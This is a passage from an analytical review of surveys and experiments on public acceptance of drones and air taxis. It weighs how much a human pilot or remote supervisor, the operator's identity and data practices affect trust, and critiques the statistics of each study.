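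*Public's Perspective on Civil Drones* (Upadrasta and Leitner, 2023) found a similar order of concerns in a survey for ADACORSA, a European Union project on flight beyond visual line of sight. The 601 respondents, mostly from Germany, Greece, Turkey, Austria and France, answered online between May 2022 and January 2023. They were most concerned about misuse and the invasion of private spaces, and least concerned about job losses. The sample was far from typical, since 63% were men, 57% had at least a master's degree and 44% had flown a drone, compared with only 19% in the six-country survey.

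### Which drones people have in mind

Answers also depend on what the drone is for. In the six-country survey, approval averaged 5.62 out of 7 for public and civil uses, such as disaster relief and research, but 4.53 for private and commercial uses, such as parcel delivery and hobby flying. That gap is about as wide as the one between Poland and Austria in general attitude. In the ADACORSA survey, police surveillance and goods transport got similar support, well below that for emergency work. A single figure for "acceptance of drones" therefore depends partly on which uses people had in mind.

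People may also be more in favour of drones that fly over areas other than their own. *Future Flight Survey 2024* (Cotton, Gosschalk and colleagues, 2024) asked 3,279 UK adults in March and April 2024 where various drones would be useful. Among rural residents, 70% thought police surveillance drones would benefit urban areas, compared with 60% of urban residents.

Very few respondents in these surveys can have lived under regular drone traffic. In the six-country survey, 63% had only seen or heard drones or had other second-hand experience, and 18% had no experience at all. Around 40% of those with no experience answered "don't know" to a question about how high drones should fly. Opinions could improve or worsen once flights begin. In the 2018 German survey, people who had heard a drone were more likely to worry about noise than those who hadn't, although the difference was not statistically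 significant (p = 0.07).

One incident can also change opinions. PwC's *Building Trust in Drones* (2019) found that 65% of 1,520 UK adults polled in April 2019 said the disruption of Gatwick Airport by reported drone sightings had made them think worse of drones.

### Drones without human intervention: the Singapore survey

For *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence*, Cheung and Ho (2026) surveyed 1,002 citizens and permanent residents of Singapore online between 28 April and 17 May 2023. Before answering, respondents had to spend at least 30 seconds on a page that defined the drones as flying "without human intervention in executing the flight mission". The definition did not say whether a supervisor could still stop or land the aircraft. Average support for developing, deploying and publicly funding these drones was 3.65 out of 5, so respondents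 leaned in favour of them even without a human at the controls.

Cheung and Ho wanted to test two explanations of why people support a new technology.

- **The knowledge deficit model** holds that people oppose a technology because they don't understand it. If so, people who know more should support it more, and public education should help.
- **The cognitive miser model** holds that people save mental effort. Instead of studying the technology, they rely on shortcuts such as their general trust in AI, what the news says, whether they believe the experts, and a rough sense of the risks and benefits.

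The researchers measured knowledge with ten true-or-false statements, for example that delivery drones often carry a camera (true). The average score was 3.66. Guessing would have earned about 5, but respondents could answer "not sure", which counted as wrong.

The researchers then used multiple regression, which estimates how strongly each factor goes with support among people who are alike on all the other factors:

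support = β₁ × (trust in AI) + β₂ × (knowledge) + β₃ × (credibility of authorities) + … + error

Each β is the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in that factor. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. The full model also includes age, gender, education and other personal details.

| Factor | Correlation with support, taken alone | β in the full model | Share of the variation in support |
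|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits | 0.59 | 0.29 | 12.4% |
| Credibility of authorities | 0.60 | 0.24 | 11.8% |
| Credibility of scientists | 0.59 | 0.21 | 10.8% |
| General trust in AI | 0.46 | 0.11 | 5.5% |
| Attention to news about the drones | 0.43 | 0.11 | 4.9% |
| Credibility of business leaders | 0.42 | −0.05 (not significant) | 3.5% |
| Knowledge | 0.25 | 0.02 (not significant) | 1.3% |
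| Perceived risks | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.09 | 0.5% |

The whole model accounts for 52% of the variation in support. Other things equal, someone who rated the authorities' credibility 0.76 points higher on the five-point scale would be about 0.19 points more supportive, while someone who got two more quiz questions right would be less than 0.02 points more supportive.

Knowledge lost its link with support in stages, because Cheung and Ho added the factors in groups. With only personal details, trust in AI and news attention in the model, the β for knowledge was 0.10 and statistically significant. It fell to 0.04 when they added the credibility of scientists, authorities and business leaders, and to 0.02 when they added perceived risks and benefits. The credibility ratings raised the explained share of variation by 16.8 percentage points, and perceived risks and benefits by 4.5. (The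 paper's discussion attributes the 16.8 points to risks and benefits, but its results table does not.)

Cheung and Ho conclude that the results mostly fit the cognitive miser model. But their full regression is a hard test for the knowledge deficit model because it compares people with the same view of the benefits, so it can miss support that knowledge raises indirectly. For example, if someone supports delivery drones after learning that they could reduce traffic, the regression attributes that support to perceived benefits rather than knowledge. Cheung and Ho's follow-up analysis is consistent with this possibility. Each extra correct answer was associated with 0.033 points more support through perceived benefits, about 0.02 points through the credibility of scientists, and about 0.02 points through the credibility of authorities.

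Participants answered the survey only once, so it can't show what causes what. Belief in the authorities may lead people to support drones, or people who already like drones may be more willing to believe officials who promote them. Cheung and Ho make no causal claim. They also warn that the results may not carry over to countries where people trust the government less or read more critical news. Most of the 39 Singaporean news articles on delivery drones that they analysed were neutral or positive.

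Britain may be one of those countries. Cotton and colleagues found that 61% of the people they surveyed distrusted the national government to serve the public's needs. When asked what would make new aircraft, including drones, feel safe to them, 67% chose approval by a regulator such as the Civil Aviation Authority, but only 34% chose a government action plan. Cheung and Ho combined trust in Singapore's government with trust in international aviation bodies, so their result can't show which mattered more.

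People who believed business leaders also tended to believe scientists, and once the model accounted for this, believing business leaders made no clear difference. This matters for companies that hope to reassure residents themselves. However, the "scientists" included engineers at drone companies, so the finding does not mean that people ignore everyone in the industry.

Everyone in the survey read the same definition, and no second group judged drones that a person could take over. The survey therefore can't show whether support would have been higher with a human in charge. It also measured "trust in AI" as a general tendency to trust AI systems, not as trust in a particular drone or its operator.

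### Does informing people raise support?

The Singapore result conflicts with the European surveys, whose researchers see information as a way to win support. In the six-country survey, how well informed people felt best predicted their attitude to drones, and Stolz and colleagues recommend better communication through social media and public events. Upadrasta and Leitner expect people to see fewer risks as their knowledge grows.

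Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured knowledge. The European respondents rated their own knowledge, while those in Singapore took a quiz. A drone hobbyist will probably feel well informed and approve of drones, but may have liked them before learning much about them. In the ADACORSA survey, the people most familiar with drones rated their knowledge at 3.83 out of 5, and the least familiar rated theirs at 1.93.

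The two DLR surveys provide some better evidence because researchers checked whether the same people changed their minds. At the end of the 2018 interviews, which lasted about 20 minutes, 20% of respondents said they had become more positive, 10% said they had become more negative, and 70% said they had not changed. In the six-country survey, the average attitude rose from 4.99 at the start to 5.11 at the end. It rose most in the UK, from 4.67 to 5.03, and hardly changed in Poland and Spain, where people were already the most favourable.

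These shifts are small, and answering questions is not the same as receiving information. The researchers measured the change within a single sitting, so it may not have lasted. They also had no comparison group that gave its opinion twice without the questions in between.

What people learn about drones probably affects their views more than how much they learn. In the Department for Transport workshops, hearing about rescue work reassured people, while hearing about thermal sensors alarmed them. A campaign that described only the rescues might raise support, but it would leave people less able to judge the risks.

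Trust also seems to matter more than knowledge. In the ADACORSA survey, people with low trust in drone technology rated their concerns 0.57 points higher on a five-point scale than people with high trust, while the corresponding gap between people with low and high knowledge was 0.26 points. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with the Singapore survey and suggests that residents will judge information partly by who provides it.

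Cheung and Ho mention one way around this problem, citing research suggesting that if information has to come from a company, naming the company later may reduce the public's distrust. This might increase acceptance, but it would be a poor way to earn trust, because people who learned that a company had held back its name would have good reason to doubt what it had told them.

### Who asked about control, responsibility and data

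Most of the surveys measured privacy as a single concern, although a few pollsters asked more specific questions. People worried about privacy could be thinking of a camera pointing into a bedroom, a company keeping the video for years, or a police officer searching it later, and each problem would need a different remedy.

The PwC poll had the most direct questions about responsibility. Of its respondents, 78% wanted drone operators to be licensed, 77% wanted them to carry insurance, and 70% were not confident that they knew whom to tell about misuse. PwC sells advice on drones, but the 70% figure is consistent with what people said in the Department for Transport workshops. When Cotton and colleagues asked where people would take a question or problem, 34% chose government departments, 27% aviation regulators and 23% their member of parliament.

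CBS News' *Who's behind the drones?* describes a poll taken after reports of unexplained drones over the US East Coast. Americans had several theories about who was controlling the drones, most often the US government, and most suspected that the government was withholding information. About half considered the drones a threat. The poll covered who was behind the drones and government secrecy, not whether a person could override the software.

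Two surveys about data show how much wording can matter. Cotton and colleagues told people in the UK that drones and electric passenger aircraft would need to record flight data, for example to navigate. Of those asked, 43% were concerned, 41% were not and 16% didn't know. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans are worried about unregulated drone delivery services* (2024) reports a poll of 1,031 US adults from 7 to 10 June 2024. Respondents first read that some people worry companies will "keep and use images, video, and data" about homes and yards, while others trust companies not to abuse their privacy. When they then had to choose between two statements, 66% said they didn't want delivery companies taking videos or images of their home.

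Excluding respondents who didn't know, 51% of the UK sample were concerned, still well below the American figure. The countries may really differ, but the wording could also explain some of the gap, since "images of my home" sounds more personal than "flight data". The introduction to the American question was about keeping images, while the answers were about taking them. The Vanderbilt group campaigns for tighter regulation of drone delivery, which is another reason to read the question along with the percentage.

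| Survey | What respondents read or heard about control | Closest question on responsibility or data |
|---|---|---|
| DLR, Germany, 2018 | The aircraft were unmanned | Worries about liability and insurance; privacy in general |
| Stolz and colleagues, six countries, 2022 | A human controls the drone, or it flies independently | Privacy in general |
| Upadrasta and Leitner, mostly Europe, 2022–23 | Pictures of delivery, construction and forestry drones | Misuse and invasion of private spaces |
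| Cheung and Ho, Singapore, 2023 | No human intervention during the flight | A quiz item on who is liable after an accident; privacy risks from location tracking |
| Cotton and colleagues, UK, 2024 | Drones have no pilot on board | Recording of flight data; whom to contact about problems |
| PwC, UK, 2019 | No definition published | Licensing, insurance and reporting of misuse |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, US, 2024 | Drones are "flying robots" | Companies taking images of homes |

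Stolz and colleagues' definition of a drone covered both those flown by remote control and those that follow a planned route by themselves. If a respondent approved of the first kind but feared the second, both opinions would have been combined into one score. None of the published results compares support for drones that a person can stop with support for drones that nobody can stop.

### Who should see drone footage

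Pollsters do not seem to have asked the public in 2025 or 2026 who should keep or see drone footage. The nearest result is from a San Francisco poll released in August 2026 by GrowSF, a group that also publishes a voter guide. According to Police1's *72% of San Francisco voters support police use of drones, live cameras*, 72% of respondents supported police use of drones and live cameras in active investigations, and 25% opposed it. The question combined two technologies and specified a purpose that most people would find easy to support. It did not cover how long police should keep the video or whether respondents would support routine patrols.

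A 2026 National Policing Institute survey, *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, suggests that such details could change the answer. The institute asked 1,435 US adults about police cameras that automatically read number plates. According to Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* (2026), 54% opposed police use of these cameras, yet nearly 60% wanted to keep existing programmes. Many said that extra safeguards would increase their support. People might feel the same about drones, but they might also demand stricter limits because a drone can follow someone and look over a fence.

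How much people care about who holds data may depend on what it is used for. In a 2025–26 survey by DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, 75% of adults were comfortable with the public sector using data to find patterns and trends, but only 54% were comfortable with businesses doing so. When the purpose was to make better decisions and deliver services, the figures were nearly equal, at 79% for the public sector and 77% for businesses. These questions were not about drones, but the answers suggest that a poll on drone footage would need to cover both who holds the footage and what they want it for.

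## Experiments on whether a human in control raises trust

Experiments can compare trust in aircraft with and without a human in control, which the surveys did not do. Researchers randomly assign people to versions that differ only in who or what flies the aircraft. If one group then reports more trust, that difference is the likely reason.

Most of these experiments are about air taxis, small electric aircraft that would carry a few passengers across a city. A pilot on board makes people trust an air taxi somewhat more. The evidence that a person on the ground has the same effect is much weaker, and hardly any of it comes from people who would be underneath the aircraft.

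### Moving the pilot further away

Chancey and Politowicz (2020), in *Public Trust and Acceptance for Concepts of Remotely Operated Urban Air Mobility*, compared five ways of supervising an air taxi. The two NASA researchers recruited 200 US adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read about an affordable service with hundreds of aircraft over one city, along with one of five descriptions of the pilot's role. They then rated, from 1 to 100, their trust in the automation, their trust in the pilot or operator, and their intention to use the service.

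| Person in charge | Role in the description | Trust in automation | Trust in the person | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard pilot | Entirely responsible for the aircraft | 66.6 | 67.7 | 55.6 |
| Remote control pilot | Entirely responsible for the aircraft, from the ground | 58.3 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Dedicated remote operator | Mostly responsible for one aircraft, with support from automation | 61.9 | 61.5 | 56.6 |
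| Remote operator | Monitors many aircraft and can take control in an emergency | 63.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| System manager | Monitors many aircraft and sends updates on weather and traffic, while automation is entirely responsible | 60.8 | 62.1 | 48.7 |

Willingness was highest with a dedicated remote operator and lowest with a remote control pilot, who had the same responsibility as the pilot on board. It did not fall steadily as the pilot was farther from the aircraft. Each group had about 40 people, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 15 points. The largest gap in intention is 10 points, so the averages don't show that people preferred any of the five arrangements over the others.

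People trusted a remote control pilot about 10 points less than an onboard pilot. But they trusted a remote operator who could take control about as much as a system manager whose description mentioned no such power.

Chancey and Politowicz then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect on intention came through trust. They followed Lee and See in dividing trust into three parts: performance (what the automation or person does), process (how they do it) and purpose (why they do it). For example, trust in the automation's purpose was 9.87 points lower with a remote control pilot than with an onboard pilot. Each additional point of that trust was associated with 0.55 more points of intention, so the estimated loss of intention through this part of trust is 9.87 × 0.55, or about 5.4 points.

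Five of these indirect effects were statistically significant:

| Compared with an onboard pilot | Type of trust | Change in intention through that trust | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control pilot | In the automation: purpose | −5.43 | −11.88 to −0.17 |
| Remote control pilot | In the person: overall | −13.15 | −23.95 to −2.19 |
| Remote control pilot | In the person: process | −4.03 | −8.65 to −0.62 |
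| Remote control pilot | In the person: purpose | −6.91 | −13.89 to −0.49 |
| Remote operator | In the person: process | −3.73 | −8.16 to −0.39 |

Overall trust in the automation had no significant indirect effect. Most of the loss came through trust in the person on the ground, which suggests that mentioning such a person may not reassure the public.

This evidence is fragile, however. The 13-point loss is larger than the 9-point gap in average intention because the two researchers also estimated an offsetting rise of about 4 points that did not pass through trust, and that rise was well within its margin of error. They estimated 32 indirect effects, and several of the five significant ones had ranges that nearly reached zero, so some may be due to chance. They also warn that participants may have found it hard to imagine a new kind of transport from a written description.

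### A virtual flight with and without a pilot

Janotta and Hogreve (2024), in *Ready for take-off?*, gave people something closer to a real flight. In their first study, 261 people put on virtual-reality headsets in a German university laboratory, boarded an air taxi with three other passengers, flew across a city and landed. The simulation lasted four and a half minutes. Participants were assigned at random to one of two versions:

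- **With a pilot.** The aircraft flew itself, but a trained pilot on board monitored it and could take over manually. Participants saw the pilot as they entered.
- **Without a pilot.** The aircraft flew itself, and there was no pilot on board.

Afterwards, participants rated their trust in air taxis, how much they expected to enjoy flying in them, their anxiety, the benefits, the safety, and their intention to use them. Janotta and Hogreve connected the answers in a path model, which represents a chain of possible causes as a set of arrows:

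1. A pilot on board changes trust.
2. Trust changes enjoyment, anxiety, perceived benefit and perceived safety.
3. Each of those four changes the intention to use air taxis.

Every arrow has a coefficient in standard deviations, like the β values in the Singapore survey. Multiplying the coefficients along a path gives that path's effect, and adding the effects of all the paths gives the total effect.

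| Path from pilot to intention | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, then enjoyment | 0.20 × 0.521 × 0.272 | 0.028 |
| Trust, then anxiety | 0.20 × (−0.625) × (−0.229) | 0.029 |
| Trust, then perceived benefit | 0.20 × 0.35 × 0.236 | 0.017 |
| Trust, then perceived safety | 0.20 × 0.416 × 0.194 | 0.016 |
| **All four paths** | | **0.090** |

The anxiety path is positive because both of its steps are negative. More trust goes with less anxiety, and less anxiety goes with a stronger intention to fly. The paper's results table has slightly different coefficients for some arrows, but they also add up to 0.09.

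The standard deviation of intention was 1.49 points on the seven-point scale, so 0.09 standard deviations is about 0.13 points. This probably understates the difference a pilot makes, because the coefficient of 0.20 appears to measure the pilot variable in standard deviations too. When half the participants have a pilot and half do not, one standard deviation is only half the step from "no pilot" to "pilot". In a study of this size, a difference of just 0.20 standard deviations in trust between the two groups would not have reached the significance level that Janotta and Hogreve report. Doubling the figures to cover the full step, a pilot would then raise trust by about 0.4 standard deviations, or half a point out of seven, and intention by 0.18 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a point.

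That is a small effect on intention. Most people would give the same answer on a seven-point scale with or without a pilot.

### The online replication

Many participants in the first study were young and may have enjoyed using the headset itself. The average enjoyment rating was 6.28 out of 7. For the second study, Janotta and Hogreve recruited 341 people through an online panel and showed them a video of the same simulation. These participants were 46 years old on average, compared with 30 in the laboratory, and rated their enjoyment at 4.57 on average.

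The pilot had almost the same effect on trust, with a coefficient of 0.183. The four paths to intention add up to 0.12, or about half a point on the seven-point scale after doubling. Enjoyment accounts for 60% of that total. The path through perceived safety was not statistically significant.

Janotta and Hogreve suggest that people take safety for granted, so a lack of it would put them off but more of it does not attract them. If so, a pilot may appeal to passengers more by making the flight feel more pleasant than by convincing them that the aircraft is safe. Similarly, the pilot's effect on how much participants said they would pay for the flight came through enjoyment and perceived benefit, but not through anxiety or safety.

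Janotta and Hogreve found that risk aversion strengthened the pilot's effect on trust (0.266). They measured risk aversion with three statements about new products, such as being reluctant to try them. If this figure is on the same scale as the pilot's average effect of 0.183, the effect would be about 0.45 for someone one standard deviation more risk-averse than average and close to zero for someone one standard deviation less risk-averse. The average could therefore understate how much a pilot matters to some passengers. Because the statements were about new technology, they may not identify people who are afraid of crashing or of being filmed.

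The randomised experiment supports only the first arrow in the model, because the researchers assigned who saw a pilot but measured trust and enjoyment through ratings. Someone who already liked the idea of air taxis might have given high ratings for trust, enjoyment and intention alike, which would make the later arrows look stronger than they are. The total of 0.09 also leaves out any effect of the pilot that does not pass through trust. Janotta and Hogreve do not report such an effect. They also do not report the average intention in each group, and comparing those averages would have been a simpler test.

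They recommend that companies explore remote supervision to earn trust, and suggest a button that connects passengers to a representative on the ground, or a virtual avatar in the cabin. Neither of their experiments included a remote human, so the results don't directly support this recommendation. An avatar could also make passengers feel accompanied without giving anyone more control over the flight.

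### When the pilot moves to the ground

*Willingness to use urban air mobility (UAM) as an airport shuttle* (Kim and Zhang, 2025) analyses survey answers from 1,613 people in South Korea who had used Incheon International Airport. Each person rated three versions of an air taxi to the airport: one with a pilot on board, one flown by a remote pilot, and one that was fully autonomous.

About 58% of respondents were willing to use the version with a pilot on board, but only about 31% were willing to use the remotely piloted version, and about the same share were willing to use the fully autonomous one. Answers for these last two versions were distributed nearly identically across the scale, from "not willing to use at all" to "definitely will use". A pilot on the ground seems to have given these respondents almost none of the reassurance that a pilot on board did.

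In the NASA experiment, average trust dropped when the pilot left the aircraft but did not fall steadily after that. This pattern fits the Korean result better than it fits Kim and Zhang's description of the experiment, that trust fell as the pilot became more remote.

The Korean survey was not a clean experiment, because more than the pilot changed between versions.

| | Pilot on board | Remotely piloted | Fully autonomous |
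|---|---|---|---|
| Available from | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Speed | 150 km/h | 240 km/h | 300 km/h |
| Range | 100 km | 200 km | 300 km |
| Willing to use it | About 58% | About 31% | About 31% |

Some respondents may have rejected the later versions because they would not be available for years. Others may have liked the autonomous version's higher speed, which could have offset a real loss of confidence from removing the remote pilot. Kim and Zhang also suggest that people may have rated the last two versions alike because both were too unfamiliar to imagine.

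Once the model accounted for age, income and travel habits, men and women gave similar answers about the version with a pilot on board. For the remotely piloted version, a woman's odds of giving a more favourable answer were 0.69 times a man's, and for the autonomous version they were 0.54 times. A remote pilot may therefore matter to some people even though the overall result hardly changed, but Kim and Zhang did not test whether the gap between men and women was significantly larger for the autonomous version.

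### Pilots who share the sky with drones

In some ways, pilots of crewed aircraft resemble residents more than air taxi passengers do. They have not chosen to use the drone but could be hurt if something goes wrong. Unlike residents, they are trained to judge the risk and can steer away from it.

Ozyurek (2026), in *Collegiate Pilots' Willingness to Pilot an Aircraft in UAS Integrated Airspace*, asked 52 student pilots at a US flight school to imagine flying a small Cessna in clear weather. In the first scenario, people on the ground piloted the medium-sized and large drones in the area, and in the second, the drones were autonomous. After each scenario, the students rated seven statements about how safe, confident and willing they would feel. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two scenarios (p = 0.330).

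A p-value of 0.330 means that if the type of control made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. This does not show that the two kinds of drone are equally acceptable, because answers vary so much from person to person that a small study can easily miss a real difference.

A study's statistical power is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size. If the true difference between the scenarios were 0.2 standard deviations of the individual changes in rating, a study of 52 people would detect it only about 30% of the time. It would detect a difference of 0.4 about 80% of the time. Ozyurek's result is therefore some evidence against a large difference, but very little evidence for or against a small one.

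The design may also have hidden a difference. Everyone read about the remotely piloted drones first, so some students may have repeated their answers for the second scenario. In both scenarios, the drones flew separately from crewed aircraft. Ozyurek chose separated airspace because earlier research had found pilots most positive about it, and argued that this would make differences easier to see. But if most students already felt safe because of this separation, a remote pilot could do little to make them feel safer.

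Ozyurek presents the result in the abstract as a sign that human control is not a main factor for these students. In the discussion, Ozyurek more carefully calls the findings "inconclusive", which is the better reading.

Vempati, Woods and Winter had found a significant difference four years earlier, in *Pilots' willingness to operate in urban air mobility integrated airspace* (2022). According to AVweb's *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy*, they asked 380 US pilots about highly automated air taxis that shared the sky with crewed aircraft. Professional pilots were more willing to fly near an air taxi with a pilot on board than near one that someone monitored remotely.

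The two results seem to conflict because the studies made different comparisons. The 2022 study compared a human on board with a human on the ground, while the 2026 study compared a human on the ground with no human control. Both results fit the Korean pattern, in which people valued a pilot in the aircraft but made little distinction between a remote pilot and no pilot.

The difference in the questions explains the gap between students and professionals better than experience does, but experience might explain part of it. Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*, surveyed 38 drone operators. Those with at least 100 hours in crewed aircraft rated drone systems as less trustworthy than those with fewer hours, although the two groups were equally inclined to trust automation in general. But Ozyurek's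 students had flown 168 hours on average, so many would have counted as experienced in that survey.

Ozyurek recounts that some pilots in the 2022 study expressed more openness to greater autonomy in their comments, largely because they doubted whether remote pilots had the qualifications and experience to fly in shared airspace. Vempati (2020), in *Pilot's Willingness to Operate in Unmanned Aircraft System Integrated Airspace*, similarly found the most positive comments among pilots who had read about fully autonomous drones in separate airspace. Vempati's analysis suggests that the airspace mattered most to pilots, so the separation may have reassured them more than the autonomy did.

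### A robot with a hidden controller

Telling people that a robot was remotely controlled made little difference in an experiment with a ground robot, and where it did, the effect was negative. Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, invited 33 people to a house in Hatfield, England, to help a humanoid robot called Pepper look after a friend's cat. They told 16 participants that the robot was autonomous and 17 that a person was controlling it. A person actually controlled it for both groups, to keep its behaviour the same.

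The robot asked participants to show an identity document, fill the cat's bowl, play a Sudoku puzzle and dance. The two groups were about equally likely to comply. For example, 13 of the 16 people in the "autonomous" group showed their identity document, as did 12 of the 17 in the "remotely controlled" group.

The groups also rated the robot as similarly capable, ethical and reliable. The only significant difference was in sincerity, which people rated higher when they thought the robot was autonomous (6.36 against 5.16). This may be because friendly words seem less genuine when someone in another room is choosing them.

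This single difference could easily be a fluke. Fallahi and colleagues compared the groups on four trust ratings, three social ratings and five behaviours. If these twelve comparisons were independent and the groups did not really differ, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. The groups also differed in personality, with more conscientious people in the "remotely controlled" group.

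The experiment's setup may also have made human control look unappealing. Participants in the human-control group saw the control room, and before every task the controller came to adjust the robot and announced that it was ready, so some may have concluded that the robot needed constant attention. The experiment shows little about how people would react to a drone supervisor who stays out of sight and steps in only during an emergency, but it does show that adding a human does not always increase trust.

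### Human presence and the power to intervene

A pilot on board gives passengers at least two things: a calm, trained person they can see and talk to, and someone who can take control if the automation fails. Janotta and Hogreve's participants got both at once, so their experiments can't show which one raised trust.

Some evidence suggests that having a crew member on board matters even if that person can't fly the aircraft. In a study by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, reported by the magazine Aerospace America, 77% of participants thought they could be persuaded to fly in an air taxi if a pilot or a flight attendant were on board. A flight attendant could calm passengers and help them leave the aircraft, but would not normally be able to fly it. Because the figure combines the two roles, it doesn't show how many people could be persuaded by a flight attendant alone.

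The German Aerospace Center's *How an urban air taxi system might work* describes a small study in which 30 people took short virtual flights in a cabin simulator, with or without a steward on board. The steward did not take the controls. In one experiment, the aircraft had to change its route because its landing site was unavailable. Passengers did not need the steward to feel comfortable, but having one could improve their wellbeing, especially when the route changed. They also wanted to know what the aircraft was about to do.

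The arrangements in these studies can be sorted by where the human is and whether that person can take over:

| Where the human is | Can take control | No stated power to take control |
|---|---|---|
| On board | Pilot in Janotta and Hogreve's studies | Steward in DLR's simulator |
| On the ground | Remote operator in Chancey and Politowicz's study; remote pilot in Kim and Zhang's survey | System manager in Chancey and Politowicz's study |
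| Nowhere | Not possible | Fully autonomous flight in Janotta and Hogreve's studies and Kim and Zhang's survey |

To separate the effect of a human's company from the effect of human control, researchers would need a single experiment that compares all four arrangements that include a human, using the same aircraft and questions. None of these studies did this. Comparing the steward in one study with the pilot in another would mix the effect of the role with differences in participants, simulations and rating scales.

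The NASA experiment's comparison between the remote operator and the system manager comes closest to testing the effect of the power to intervene. Both watched many aircraft from the ground, but only the operator was described as able to take control. The operator scored 1.5 points lower for trust in the person and about 4 points higher for intention to use the service, but both differences are well within the margin of error. A real effect is still possible, but the result is not evidence that participants paid much attention to what the remote human could do.

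If people respond mainly to the presence of a human, a company that advertises "a human supervises every flight" could gain more trust than its supervisors' powers justify. Describing what the supervisors can do would be more honest, though it might reassure fewer people.

### From passengers to people on the ground

A pilot on board reassures passengers, but a remote supervisor may not reassure people below. The two cases differ in where the human is, whether the human flies or supervises the aircraft, and whether the people being reassured are on board. Any one of these differences could remove the effect.

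Moving the human off the aircraft is the change with the most evidence against it. Willingness fell by almost half in the Korean survey when the pilot moved to the ground, and professional pilots were less willing to fly near an air taxi that someone monitored remotely. Passengers may also expect a pilot on board to be more careful than a remote supervisor, because a crash would endanger the pilot too.

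**The pilot becomes a supervisor.** The NASA experiment included people who monitored many aircraft, but its groups were too small to show whether the number of aircraft they monitored or their power to take over affected trust. No participants in these experiments were told that a supervisor could stop an aircraft but not steer it, which was the arrangement on the UPS flights.

**Drones are often judged by residents on the ground rather than by passengers.** Passengers choose to fly, gain something from the trip and mainly want to arrive safely. Residents may gain nothing from a drone overhead, and many worry about cameras. For them, a human controller can be part of the threat. The British workshop participants who feared being filmed by a stranger already imagined a person at the controls and wanted to know who it was.

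Evidence from people on the ground is scarce. Apart from one condition in a Nebraska experiment, the closest evidence comes from a field trial with firefighters and bystanders, described in *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024). Many participants had reservations about drones that were completely autonomous or made their own decisions, mainly because of safety and privacy. One firefighter feared that crews would rely too readily on a drone's search and not search again themselves.

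But the same participants found the trial's two-way communication inadequate. They expected to be able to give a drone spoken commands or ask it questions, and some saw this as a reason for more autonomy. One of Boucher's participants similarly disliked being unable to question a drone. For someone on the ground, a drone that can answer might be more reassuring than a distant supervisor who can't hear them. The trial did not compare drones with and without human control, so it can't show how much either feature would change trust.

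In a better experiment, researchers would fly a real drone over people who had not asked for it and tell randomly chosen groups different things about its supervision. One group might hear that a pilot was watching only this drone and could steer it, another that a supervisor was watching thirty drones and could only stop or land them, and a third that nobody could intervene. The researchers would have to tell participants the truth, or at least correct any false description afterwards. They could ask about safety and privacy separately, since a human who makes people feel safer from a crash might also make them feel more closely watched. Even a clear result would show only what people believe about human control, not whether a supervisor could prevent an accident.

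## Experiments on who operates the drone and what happens to its data

The air-taxi experiments varied where the pilot was and what the pilot could do, but residents in the British workshops cared more about who operated the drone and what happened to its footage. A few researchers have run experiments on the drone's operator, its purpose, its licence or its customers' privacy. Participants cared most about the drone's purpose, and they clearly valued licensing and registration. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how long a drone operator keeps footage or who may check it.

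### The Nebraska experiment

In *A Drone by Any Other Name*, PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues (2018) varied both the operator and the level of automation, so the two effects can be compared directly. The University of Nebraska team recruited 877 Americans through Mechanical Turk, 576 in late 2014 and 301 a year later. Each person read a short scenario, built from five interchangeable parts, about an organisation investigating possible uses of drones.

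| Part of the scenario | Versions |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Economic (such as package delivery), environmental (such as water sampling) or security (such as looking for illegal activity) |
| End user | The US government or a private US company |
| Level of automation | Computers alone; computers and trained people together; or trained people alone, by remote control |
| Name of the aircraft | Drone, aerial robot, unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) or unmanned aerial system (UAS) |
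| Framing | Promoting a benefit or preventing a harm |

Every version of each part appeared with every version of the others, making 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 144 scenarios with about six readers each. Six readers are too few to reveal much about any one scenario, but the researchers could measure the effect of automation by comparing everyone who read about fully autonomous drones, roughly 290 people, with everyone who read about partly autonomous ones.

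Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they approved of the use and how much they would support or resist it, for example by voting to allow it. Each participant's support score was the average of the two ratings. The intervals below come from the standard errors the researchers reported.

| Change in the scenario | Change in support | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Security purpose instead of environmental | −1.36 | −1.62 to −1.10 |
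| Economic purpose instead of environmental | −0.58 | −0.83 to −0.33 |
| Company instead of government | −0.26 | −0.47 to −0.05 |
| Promoting a benefit instead of preventing a harm | −0.23 | −0.44 to −0.02 |
| Hand-flown instead of partly autonomous | −0.22 | −0.47 to 0.03 |
| Fully autonomous instead of partly autonomous | −0.04 | −0.29 to 0.21 |
| "UAS" instead of "drone" | −0.18 | −0.47 to 0.11 |
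| "UAV" instead of "drone" | 0.04 | −0.25 to 0.33 |
| "Aerial robot" instead of "drone" | 0.09 | −0.20 to 0.38 |

The drone's purpose had by far the largest effect on support, accounting for about 13% of the variation, while the end user and the framing each accounted for about 0.5%. In both years, 39% of participants supported the security use, compared with around 70% for the environmental one. Part of this gap may reflect worries about recordings, since a drone used to look for crime has to watch people.

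### Operator compared with automation

Replacing the government with a company lowered support by about a quarter of a point. Making a partly autonomous drone fully autonomous lowered it by only 0.04 points, which could easily be chance. The two effects differ by 0.22 points, with a margin of error of about 0.33, so the experiment doesn't establish that people care more about the operator than about human control. A large penalty for full autonomy is unlikely, because even the largest loss within its interval would be less than a quarter of the loss from a security purpose.

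Participants also supported hand-flown drones slightly less than partly autonomous ones, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. If people mainly wanted a human at the controls, hand-flown drones should have had the most support.

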